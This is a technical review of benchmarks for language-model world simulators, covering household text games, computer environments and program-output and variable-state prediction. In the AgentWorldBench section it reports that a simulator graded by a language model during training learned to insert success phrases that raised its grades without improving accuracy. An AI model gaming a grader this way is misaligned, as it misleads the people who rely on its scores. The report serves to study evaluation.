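A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the simulator judges success correctly. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4-turbo solved 36.8% of the tasks directly and 36.6% on replay, for a ratio of 0.99. In the simulator, it had apparently solved 50%. More than a quarter of those successes were therefore false, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train agents on simulated successes. (The damage may be limited in practice. Li and colleagues trained one set of ScienceWorld agents on 1,000 simulated successes and another on 1,000 real ones, and the two performed about equally well.)

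The ratio also depends on how much the agent needs the simulator. TextWorld's instructions can spell out nearly the whole solution, such as opening the trunk, taking the key, unlocking the door and going east. An agent can follow them whatever the simulator writes, so a ratio of 0.92 is less impressive there than in ALFWorld, where the agent has to find objects.

Finally, the published averages give more weight to strong agents, because they divide one average success rate by another. In WebShop, the published average is 0.67, but the mean of the seven agents' ratios is 0.59, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio was only 0.16. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents have lower ratios because they do things that GPT-4o rarely did in the training games. When they trained a ScienceWorld simulator on games by four different agents, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's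 fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

The most striking failure is in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a prompted model without fine-tuning to simulate ALFWorld. The agent solved 93% of the tasks in the real environment and 97% in the simulator, but its commands from the simulator solved only 3% when replayed in the real environment, a ratio of 0.032. In the game the paper describes, the agent used the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't support. The simulator wrote that the object was now in place, and its output stayed consistent with that for the rest of the game. The real program would have left the object in the agent's hands.

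Five of ALFWorld's six task types end with placing an object somewhere, so this one mistake could account for most of the collapse. Long and colleagues don't report how often it occurred. If it was the main cause, the 3% shows that the model didn't know the program's commands, not that it can't keep track of a household.

### How errors accumulate

GPT-4's best score on steps that changed the state in ByteSized32-State-Prediction was 59.9%. If every step in a rollout were right with this probability, independently of the others, the chance of ten correct steps in a row would be

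0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The fine-tuned simulator's 98.6% in ScienceWorld gives a much better result even over thirty steps:

0.986³⁰ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

The same calculation for TextWorld, where the simulator scored 70.6%, gives about 3% for ten steps, yet 92% of the replayed TextWorld games succeeded. The formula is clearly a poor way to predict whether a task will succeed.

Errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because a model that is wrong about a drawer will probably be wrong each time the drawer comes up. An error rate of 1.4% per step gives 42 errors across 100 rollouts of thirty steps. If the errors are independent, about 66 rollouts are free of them. If they come in groups of six, each in a different rollout, 93 rollouts are free of errors, even though the accuracy per step is the same.

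Assuming independence can also make the forecast too optimistic. The 98.6% accuracy per step was measured on true histories of games played by GPT-4o. In a rollout, the history contains the simulator's own mistakes, and possibly the commands of a much weaker agent, so accuracy may drop as the game goes on.

The other problem is that many errors don't affect the task. Some are only differences in wording, some concern objects that nobody touches again, and some are overwritten by a later action. If the simulator wrongly has the fridge open and the agent then closes it, the fridge ends up closed in both the simulation and the environment it simulates. But an error about whether the agent is holding the mug can make every later step wrong. A tester therefore has to measure both the probability that a rollout is error-free and the probability that the task succeeds.

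### Scoring facts instead of wording

*MEMWM* (2026) introduces a measure called *structured state fidelity*, which compares the facts in two texts. For ALFWorld, a small language model turns each text into a list of facts in a fixed notation. "The drawer 1 is open. In it, you see a fork 2" becomes STATE(drawer 1, open) and IN(drawer 1, fork 2). If F is the set of true facts and G the set of predicted ones, then

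precision P = |F ∩ G| / |G|, recall R = |F ∩ G| / |F|, score = 2PR / (P + R)

This combination of precision and recall is called F1. Suppose the prediction has fork 1 in the drawer instead of fork 2. One of its two facts is right, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. Exact match would give zero, and an F1 computed over words would be above 0.9 because only one word differs.

A test with deliberately altered texts confirmed that structured state fidelity works as intended. Paraphrases scored 1 on this measure and 0 on exact match. Texts with swapped objects or places scored only 0.151, although they scored 0.925 on word overlap. The measure also correlated best with the judgments of an annotator who rated 200 predictions without seeing any scores. On ALFWorld the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for word overlap and 0.68 for exact match.

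The measure has its own weaknesses. In early checks on ScienceWorld, the language model that extracted the facts sometimes corrected the errors in a corrupted prediction, giving it a perfect score, so the researchers switched to fixed rules wherever possible. The notation for ALFWorld also can't record what the agent is carrying, and the extractor ignores descriptions of actions, so the score may not drop if the simulator writes that the agent picks up the pillow when the true reply is "Nothing happens". An error of this kind derailed the prompted simulator in Long and colleagues' example.

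*MEMWM* aims to improve simulators by giving them a memory. Before each prediction, the program retrieves notes on transition rules, earlier states and facts that the model tends to get wrong. The main result is that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.876 on ALFWorld, 206% higher than the 0.286 it scored with ordinary fine-tuning. That baseline looks abnormally low, because a model with one billion parameters reached 0.815 with ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without memory raised the larger model to 0.848, so memory added 0.028.

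It helped more in WebShop, where the notes include pages from the store. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.814 to 0.884. This gain depends on how the score weights prices, product codes and buttons, and falls to 0.005 under one alternative weighting. Agents benefited less than the simulators did. The success rate of the stronger of two agent models rose from 51.4% to 55.6% in ALFWorld but fell slightly, from 20.6% to 19.9%, in unseen ScienceWorld tasks.

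VirtualHome, a 3D household simulator, supplies the facts about its environment, so nobody needs to extract them. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes its states as lists of relations such as "faucet inside bathroom" or "character hold bread-slice". The two homes used in *Schema-Guided Scene-Graph Reasoning based on Multi-Agent Large Language Model System* (2025) contain 115 objects and eight types of relation, along with the objects' properties and states. A tester could give a model the list for one state and an action, then check the predicted list object by object and score the relations that change separately.

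Existing tests on VirtualHome often use the labels to score something other than a model's predictions of the house's state. The Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark that *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) runs on VirtualHome, has four tasks. One of them scores the model's plan: the model writes a whole sequence of actions, and the simulator checks whether the sequence runs and reaches the goal.

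### Writing the state down

In the work described so far, the simulator has to work out the current state from a growing transcript. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, had models write the state down as a list of facts and then predict from the list. The model first reads the history and writes the current state. It then writes the next state based on the current state and the next action. Finally, it writes the reply based on the next state and that same action.

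After the first step, the model can still see the history in the *leaky* version but not in the *strict* version. If two histories lead to the same written state but require different replies, a strict model can't get both right. So if all its replies are right, the written state must contain everything needed to predict them. A leaky model could write the same useless sentence as its state every time and still predict perfectly from the history.

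Gao and colleagues trained both versions on TextWorld and ScienceWorld. They scored the replies by their facts, and the written states against the true facts needed to produce the next reply. With a 4-billion-parameter model on TextWorld, the results were:

| Version | Reply, 1 step | Reply, 9 steps | State, 1 step | State, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.693 | 0.433 | 0.290 | 0.106 |
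| Strict | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.305 | 0.210 |

After nine steps, the strict version's state score is about twice the leaky version's, but it is still low and well below the score for the replies. A strict model predicts each reply from only the written state and the action, so either the state contains useful information that the score doesn't count, or the model bases part of the reply on what is typical of TextWorld. A low state score is therefore weaker evidence of a bad state than it looks.

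Strict prediction also changes how errors can grow. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps, the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L). With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.5, the error stays below 0.04 however long the rollout is. If L is above 1, the bound grows without limit. Whether L is below 1 depends on the dynamics the model has learned, and Gao and colleagues note that the strict design doesn't guarantee it.

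*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tries to avoid feeding predictions back into the model at all. The model is given the starting state and all the coming actions. In one pass, it writes a short list of changes for each action, and ordinary code applies them to the state. As in state-difference prediction, the model doesn't have to copy unchanged facts. The changes already written stay in the model's context, so an early mistake may still influence later ones.

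They compared the new method with a simulator that predicts one reply at a time from the history. Both predicted the same replies from one step earlier and from ten steps earlier, so the ten-step targets were no harder. In ScienceWorld, the step-by-step simulator's score for facts fell from 94.5 at one step to 73.7 at ten, while the new method's fell from 96.4 to 89.4. In Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, the step-by-step simulator was better over one and five steps but worse from ten steps on.

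Wang, Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of an error by adding a false weekly loss of $5,000 to the written state in CEO-Bench, a simulated company. Over horizons of one to ten steps, a simulator that fed each predicted state into the next prediction lost 11.1 points on average, while the new method lost 1.7. An irrelevant false fact made almost no difference to either, so the drop wasn't just a reaction to odd input.

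Another of their experiments tested whether the simulators used the actions. They took one company history and continued it in three ways, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. A good simulator's prediction for the growth plan should be closest to what happened under that plan. After they corrected for how far apart the outcomes were, only the new method matched plans to outcomes better than chance. The two simulators that predicted replies directly from the history had average accuracy scores above 80, but on this test they did worse than a forecaster that wasn't given the plan. A tester can run the same check on a simulated household by keeping the history fixed and changing one command.

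### Terminals, apps and websites

Exact match is even less suitable for computer environments, where much of the output is arbitrary. The Qwen Team built AgentWorldBench to test *Qwen-AgentWorld* and other models in seven areas, including command-line terminals, Android apps and web search. It has 2,170 test cases taken from real sessions, each requiring a single prediction. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and grades it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The contents of a file that the agent has just written must match exactly, but any plausible version number for preinstalled software is accepted, as is any number that looks like a process ID. The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54.7 for the same Qwen model without the special training. These scores are average grades, not percentages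 of correct predictions. Web search was the hardest area, with a top score of 37.8.

Because a language model graded its output during training, the simulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grades without making the simulation more accurate. The Qwen Team countered this partly with programs that check some answers automatically. They also removed app and website training examples in which the screen didn't change, because these would have taught the model to copy the previous screen.

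Long and colleagues' own simulator, Trace2Env, needs no training. A language model reads recordings of an environment and compiles a "worldbook" of its commands, rules and typical replies. During a simulation, a second model uses the worldbook and keeps a separate record of the current state, and a program checks each proposed change before saving it. If the agent deletes a file, the terminal may print nothing, but the record shows that the file is gone, so a later attempt to open it fails. In ALFWorld, 40 recorded games were enough to raise the consistency ratio from 0.032 to 0.914.

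Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average grade on single predictions in seven computer environments from 69.5 to 75.9. Putting the worldbook into an ordinary prompt raised it to 74.4, so most of the gain came from knowing the environment's rules rather than from keeping a separate record of its state. But single predictions start from a true history, and the record can help more when the simulator has to rely on its own earlier replies.

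## Predicting what a program outputs and what its variables hold

Computer programs avoid several problems that made the household scores hard to interpret. The prompt can show all the code and the starting input, so the model doesn't have to guess hidden information such as the contents of a closed drawer. The rules come from a documented programming language rather than the conventions of one game engine. An interpreter supplies the right answer, which is usually a number, a list or a short string, so exact match seldom rejects a correct prediction over its wording.

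Some programs are bad tests of how well a language model predicts output. If the output depends on the clock or on random numbers, nobody can work it out from the code alone. Other programs, such as those that compute a cryptographic hash, are predictable in principle but need a great deal of arithmetic.

A test of whether a model can simulate programs must also prevent it from running the code. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), an agent that was built on the model GLM 5.2 and could run programs solved all 1,600 tasks in a well-known benchmark of program prediction. This is weak evidence about simulation, since the agent could run the code instead of predicting the result.

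### Short functions and their outputs

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A language model generated about 102,000 candidate functions. Gu and colleagues removed those with difficult arithmetic, long running times or random results, because they wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. In the output half of the benchmark, the model being tested receives a function and an input and predicts what the function returns.

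One function removes all trailing "a"s from a string and then all trailing "e"s. If the input is "xxxxaaee", the first command is a static transition, meaning it changes nothing, because the string ends in "e". The second command leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is what the two commands would produce in the opposite order.

In early 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs when it answered directly and about 82% when it reasoned in writing first. By October 2025, Copet and colleagues' model, trained on recorded program runs, reached 94.0% with written reasoning (*CWM*, 2025). Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 427 other short programs and found success rates between 85% and 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input (*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, 2025).

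Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart. A short output also reveals little about the run that produced it. Some CRUXEval functions can return only two values, so a guess is right half the time. On two of these, GPT-4 was consistently wrong even when it wrote out its reasoning, while other models sometimes answered correctly. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks because they typically test inputs and outputs but not what happens in between.

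A wrong output can also mislead, because the model may have got every step right and only misreported the result. In one of Abdollahi and colleagues' cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but reported "aaayyyaab". About 8% of the failures on valid inputs were of this kind.

### Four questions about the same program

In October 2026, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, published a benchmark that asks about intermediate values directly. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The rest are 30 textbook algorithms and a single library routine with 30 different inputs. Each case comes with four questions:

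1. What does the program print, given an input that leads to a short run?
2. What does the same program print, given an input that leads to a longer run?
3. During the longer run, what values do certain variables hold at a set point inside a loop?
4. What values do the same variables hold immediately after that loop ends?

For the last two questions, Chen and colleagues added a few lines of code that print the variables and stop the program. They kept a case only if repeated runs gave identical answers and at least one variable differed between the two checkpoints. A model that gives the same values for both checkpoints is therefore wrong about at least one checkpoint.

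The test covered four models in seven settings. Three models ran both with high reasoning and with reasoning off, and GLM-5.3 ran only with high reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's minimal setting. Each question went to a fresh session without tools, and only one answer counted. The table gives the percentage of completed responses that were correct.

| Setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Inside the loop | After the loop |
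|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With high reasoning, the scores lie within 11 points on the first question but spread over 49 points on the third. A test with only short outputs would have made Qwen3.8-27B look nearly as good as GPT-5.6 Sol.

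The first two questions use identical code, so Chen and colleagues also compared the answers case by case. Across 2,397 pairs from the Python programs, the model was right only on the shorter input in 528 and only on the longer input in 147. Those 147 were not necessarily luck, because a longer run may end in a simpler answer. For the four high-reasoning settings alone, the counts were 339 and 26. The settings without reasoning had far fewer right answers on the shorter input, so fewer could become wrong on the longer one.

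The net loss over all seven settings was 15.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1. Chen and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole programs, since the seven answers about each program are not independent.

### One case worked by hand

One of the Python programs reads a string of zeros and ones. It combines the digits of each substring from left to right with NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, and counts the substrings whose result is 1.

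Checking every substring separately would be slow. The program instead goes through the string once and keeps two counts for the substrings that end at the current digit: *cnt0* for those with result 0 and *cnt1* for those with result 1. At each new digit it computes the next counts, *dp0* and *dp1*, from the old ones:

| New digit | dp0 | dp1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | cnt0 + cnt1 |
| 1 | cnt1 | cnt0 + 1 |

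If the new digit is 0, the single digit "0" has result 0 and every longer substring has result 1, because NAND with a 0 always gives 1. If the new digit is 1, every earlier result flips, and the single digit "1" adds one more substring with result 1. The program then adds dp1 to a running total, *ans*, and copies dp0 and dp1 into cnt0 and cnt1.

The short input is 00110. All the counts start at zero, and the run goes like this:

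| Step | Digit | dp0 | dp1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9, which is the answer to the first question.

The long input is "01" repeated 501 times (1,002 digits), and the program prints 251502. The third question asks for the values of ans, cnt1 and dp1 just before step 502 of this run, which are 63250, 500 and 500. A model that runs one step too many would answer 63252, 2 and 2, so the question also tests whether the model stops in the right place. The fourth question asks for the same variables after step 1,002, when they are 251502, 2 and 2.

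### What the lower state scores can mean

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.0% on the long output and about 65% on the state questions. Poor variable tracking may explain only part of this drop, because the state questions also add lines to the source code and require the model to understand where the program stops and to answer with a structured list instead of the program's normal output.

A list also has more parts to get wrong. In the NAND program, the answer to the second question is the final output, ans, while the answer to the fourth must include ans and two other variables.

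GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning broke the required outer format in only 18 of 1,600 responses, compared with 396 for GLM-5.3 and 429 for Qwen3.8-27B with high reasoning. Chen and colleagues still gave credit when they could extract a correct answer. But they didn't record why each response ended, so they can't say how many of the failures came from a length limit, which makes the low state scores of the two weaker models harder to interpret.

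The longer inputs do not isolate the number of steps either. They can send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require longer answers. Chen and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors with a statistical analysis of 8,721 Python predictions. They measured the number of steps, the largest size the state reached, and the *cumulative state load*, which adds up the size of the state over the whole run:

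L = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_T|

|S_t| is the size of the state at step t, and T is the number of steps. A program that holds three values for 1,000 steps has a load of 3,000, if each value counts as one unit. If models kept every variable in mind at every step, a higher load should mean more errors. After adjusting for the model setting, the type of question and the collection the program came from, Chen and colleagues found no such relationship. Each doubling of the load went with error odds 0.86 times as high, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.01. The three measures are strongly correlated, and the adjustment for question type absorbs much of the contrast between short and long runs, so this doesn't show that length is harmless.

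The library routine lowers all the scores. It comes from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, and finds a minimum-cost flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the routine's 120 questions, none of them about state, and the other six settings answered none. Without the routine's 30 cases, the two state scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning would be about 71% and 69%. The routine doesn't help rank the models, and one routine can't represent library code in general.

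Many of the remaining programs are public contest solutions that the models may have seen in training. The inputs were newly chosen, but a model that recognises an algorithm may be able to predict its output without following the code.

### A right output without the right steps

The NAND program shows how a model could get the final output right without tracking the variables. At step n, exactly n substrings end at the current digit, so dp0 and dp1 always add up to n. On the long input, every odd step reads a 0 and adds n − 1 to ans, while every even step reads a 1 and adds 2. The total is therefore

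(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1000) + 501 × 2 = 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502

Someone who notices the pattern can finish in two lines without knowing what cnt1 was at step 317. The same formula gives the checkpoint values. After 501 steps, ans is (0 + 2 + … + 500) + 250 × 2 = 63,250. So even a correct value from partway through the loop doesn't prove that the model ran the loop step by step.

A shortcut like this is correct reasoning about the program, and most programmers would prefer it to making 1,002 updates by hand. But a correct answer reached this way doesn't show that the model can reliably simulate the program step by step. If a model went through all 1,002 steps and made errors independently, it would need to get each step right about 99.97% of the time to have a 77% chance of a correct final answer. An irregular string would be a better test of that reliability because it gives the model no simple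 pattern to sum.

A model given the right formula can also still get the answer wrong. In a pilot with 12 difficult programs, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a checked rule about each program, such as a recurrence. Its correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 in one version of the test and stayed at 24 in the other. Some responses stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value.

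In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between accuracy on outputs and accuracy on intermediate values. They tested eight models on 60 programming problems, each with several equivalent programs. Asked to answer directly, GPT-5 predicted every output correctly for 84.6% of the problems but correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values. The researchers call this "superficial execution", meaning that the model reaches the right output without correctly following the steps.

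The prompt probably explains much of that gap. With two worked examples and an instruction to go step by step, GPT-5 answered 64.9% of the same questions correctly. Claude 4.5 scored 62.4% even when asked directly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 68.0%, although both were clearly worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs. With the step-by-step prompt, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68%, a surprisingly narrow range for models of such different strength. Some of the questions, which language models wrote and human experts checked, may be ambiguous.

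*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, June 2026) describes TraceEval, a test that requires a model to predict much more of a program's run. Its 1,050 programs in 14 languages print a line at many points during execution, for example when a variable changes or a branch begins, and the model has to predict all of these lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without tools got the whole trace right in 5.6% of cases and scored 30.8% on a measure based on matching pairs of consecutive lines. The programs were chosen to be hard. Gupta and colleagues removed those that neither of two smaller models could predict at all, then kept the 75 in each language on which the two models had done worst.

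### Keeping the state in text

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score from 25.2% to 74.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 8.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6.3% to 39.4%. These gains of 33 to 55 points are larger than most differences between models. Without reasoning, no model scored above 13% on either kind of state question.

One likely reason is that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations in a single forward pass. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the example of a shell game, in which somebody repeatedly swaps two of five objects and the player has to say where each one ends up. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this in one pass for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

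Writing down intermediate values removes this limit. After step 3 of the short NAND run, the model can write "cnt0 = 1, cnt1 = 2, ans = 3" and compute step 4 from those numbers instead of starting over. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that the text carries results from the network's deep layers back to its early ones, where another round of computation can begin. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that simulates a simple computer by writing a fixed number of memory entries for each step.

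The text then grows with the length of the run. At 20 tokens per step, the long NAND run would take about 20,000 tokens, so finding a formula would save a model a lot of text. Long reasoning can also leave no room for an answer. On TraceEval, this made the small model gpt-oss-20b score lower with high reasoning than with medium.

The construction proves that a transformer can keep its state in text. It doesn't show whether trained models do, and the results of two experiments on this seem to conflict.

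In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to multiply large numbers and to find the best path through a grid while writing out each intermediate result. The model did about as well when it wrote only numbers and symbols. When they replaced one written number with a random one, later steps and the final answer usually changed to match, as they would if somebody changed a variable in a running program. The main exceptions were easy steps such as multiplying by 1, where the model copied the other number and ignored the altered value.

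In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on CRUXEval. Models wrote down the variables after each step and then the output, and the researchers edited a value in this trace. The answers of Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases before the edit, but with the edited trace in only 17%. The researchers infer that capable models often ignore the trace and compute the output again from the source code.

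The results may disagree because the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues' model failed on larger multiplications when it had to answer directly, so it needed the written numbers. CRUXEval functions are short enough that a strong model can often answer without them. An edited trace also contradicts the code in the same prompt, so it is reasonable for a model to follow the code. Long runs such as the 1,002-step loop are probably more like the multiplications, but neither experiment tested them.

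When a model reasons before answering, its score measures the network together with the reasoning text it writes. Testers should report the reasoning setting. They should also keep the reasoning text where the provider allows it, because an early wrong value there may explain a wrong output.

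## Finding where a simulated program run goes wrong

A wrong output shows that a simulated run failed, but not where. If a model writes out every executed line and the values of the variables, a tester can compare that record with a real run and look for the first difference. Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released at the end of September 2025, writes its predictions in this form. *CWM* describes how Meta's researchers trained it on recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions, along with contest solutions and the test suites of real software projects.

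### Training on recorded runs

Each recording is an execution trace that alternates between the program's variables and the line that runs next. Take a small function that adds up squares:

```
def squares(n):
    s = 0
    for k in range(n):
        s += k * k
    return s
```

For squares(3), the body of the function produces this trace:

| Values before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|
| n = 3 | s = 0 |
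| s = 0 | for k in range(n) |
| k = 0 | s += k * k |
| no change | for k in range(n) |
| k = 1 | s += k * k |
| s = 1 | for k in range(n) |
| k = 2 | s += k * k |
| s = 5 | for k in range(n) |
| no change | return s |

The function returns 5. The table lists only new values, while the real format has two dots in place of each unchanged one.

At every step, the model predicts both which line runs next and what the variables hold. In code without loops or branches, the next line to run is the next one in the source. At the end of each pass through a loop, the model has to work out whether the loop runs again.

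On CRUXEval, the benchmark of short Python functions, an average of 96.9% of the model's states and 96.5% of its lines matched the real trace. These traces have roughly 20 steps, so if errors were independent, only about 53% of the traces would be free of state errors. The model still got 88% of the outputs right, so the errors must cluster or often leave the output unaffected, as in the simulated households.

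Meta's researchers measured the effect of the traces on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy at predicting program outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. It rose to 22.1% only when the researchers also added recordings of agents working on software. At this size, learning to simulate short functions apparently did not help the models repair large programs.

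The full-size model can also answer CRUXEval questions by reasoning in ordinary language. This gave about 94% correct outputs, compared with 87.7% for traces, but took 1,164 tokens on average rather than 497. Before reinforcement learning, traces were more accurate, with 87.3% correct compared with 83.3% for ordinary-language reasoning. Reinforcement learning then gave the model extensive practice at solving problems through written reasoning, so the final comparison partly reflects which format it had practised more.

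### Sorting the failures

In February 2026, Rahmani used the model's traces to look for the causes of its errors. The model got 85.0% of the 800 CRUXEval problems right and 14.2% wrong, and ran out of output space on the remaining 0.8%. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the published shares.

| Type of output | Share of all outputs | Share of wrong answers | Error rate |
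|---|---|---|---|
| String | 46.4% | 72.8% | about 22% |
| Integer | 12.1% | 11.4% | about 13% |
| List | 24.6% | 8.8% | about 5% |
| Dictionary | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |

HumanEval, a second set of Python functions, showed a similar pattern. Strings were 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, although there were only 32 wrong answers.

The type of a program's output is only a rough guide to the type of error. One of the failed programs removes letters from a list while looping over it, a well-known trap in Python, and then returns the remaining letters as a string. This is a string failure in a count by output type, but the difficulty is in the loop. Another program compares the first and last positions of each letter in a text and returns an integer, so a mistake about the string is counted as an integer failure. A tester can use the count to identify a possible cause, but then needs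 an experiment to check it.

### Same depth, different data

In Rahmani's experiment, the model had to evaluate nested functions, such as f(g(h(x))) at depth three. The aim was to keep the structure of the programs fixed and change only the type of data.

For seven types other than strings, including lists, sets and numbers, the model got all ten test cases right at depth five. For strings, Rahmani first tested 25 functions one at a time and kept the 15 on which the model was at least 90% accurate. The average for those 15 was 95.3%. With 100 random combinations at each depth, accuracy then fell steeply:

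| Depth | Accuracy on strings | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The right-hand column is 0.953 raised to the depth. Small, independent errors in the single functions clearly can't explain the fall.

Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenization, because the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what surrounds them. In one example, a program uses Python's *rsplit* to split the text "a-.-.b" at every "-.". The right answer is "a", an empty string and "b", but the model wrote "a", "-" and "b". The separator "-." is a single token (number 14863) by itself, but the longer text is divided into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", which doesn't include that token. A model that searches for the token won't find the separator, so it has to use the characters within each token instead. When functions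 are nested, each one can change how the whole string divides into tokens, and the model has to simulate the next function from the new tokens.

This is a plausible account of the *rsplit* error, but the nesting experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A model with a true accuracy of 74% would get ten out of ten about 5% of the time, though all 70 correct answers together make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. A bigger problem is that the programs differ in more than their data. The functions for other types are single short expressions, such as adding 0 to the end of a list or returning a value unchanged, while several of the string functions contain loops. Some string functions also make the string longer. For example, putting a hyphen between the letters of "qgjucy" turns 6 characters into 11, and other functions repeat the entire string. Later functions in the nest may therefore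 receive much longer inputs than the ones on which the model scored 95.3%.

A fairer comparison would use the same operations on strings and lists. A tester could ask the model to reverse, shorten or extend the string "abcd", and then the list of its four letters. If the model failed only on the string, tokenization would be a much more likely cause.

Rahmani tested whether hidden intermediate values caused the failures by rewriting failed programs so that these values appeared in the trace. A nested expression became several assignments, and a search for a single character became a loop over the text. The score on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but the string combinations gained only three to five points. Even these gains may overstate the benefit. Rahmani rewrote only programs the model had already failed, so the scores could not go down, and any second attempt might fix a few errors.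 The small gain on strings is not good evidence against the tokenization account, since few of the nested functions contain the searches that Rahmani expanded.

### Shuffling variables over many steps

The third experiment tests whether the model can keep track of variables over a long run. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) designed the task in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* as a shell game in Python, in which each line rearranges the values of the variables. Rahmani gives an example in which the variables a, b and c start as 6, 6 and 8. The first command gives a the value of b, b the value of c, and c the value of a. The second command swaps the values of a and b.

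Python reads all the old values before it assigns any new ones. So a, b and c are 6, 8 and 6 after the first command, and 8, 6 and 6 after the second.

In the example, the model copied the first command correctly and wrote the correct values after it. It then wrote "a, b, c = c, a, b" instead of the second command, followed by the values 6, 6 and 8. These values are wrong for the program, but they are what the invented command would produce. A tester who looked only at the final values would conclude that the model had lost track of the variables, when it had updated them correctly for the command it wrote.

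The test uses five variables and between 8 and 128 rearrangements. When the model wrote both the lines and the values, its accuracy fell to 0% at 64 or more steps. Rahmani then used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct line at every step, and scored only the values. Accuracy was still about 90% after 128 steps. Rahmani concludes that wrong lines cause most of the failures in long runs, and that the model can track the state reliably when the lines are right.

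Whether that follows depends on what else the model received. In the paper, Rahmani describes replacing only the line. In a blog post about the same experiment, Rahmani writes that the correct state also went in after each command, "breaking the error chain". The two procedures measure different things:

| What the tester supplies at each step | What the final state then measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A full rollout, including the choice of lines |
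| The correct line | Updates that build on the model's own earlier states |
| The correct line and the correct state after it | A single update from a true state |

Suppose the model received only the correct lines. A wrong value would then usually persist to the end, because later lines only move values around. To get 90% of the final states right after 128 steps, with independent errors, the model would need to make each update correctly with probability

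0.9^(1/128) ≈ 0.9992

This would be very reliable state tracking, and Rahmani's conclusion would stand.

If the correct states went in as well, an error at step 40 would be gone by step 41. The final score would then measure one update at the end of a long text, and 90% would be a rather poor result. With an error rate of 10% per step, the chance of getting through 128 steps without a mistake is

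0.9^128 ≈ 0.0000014

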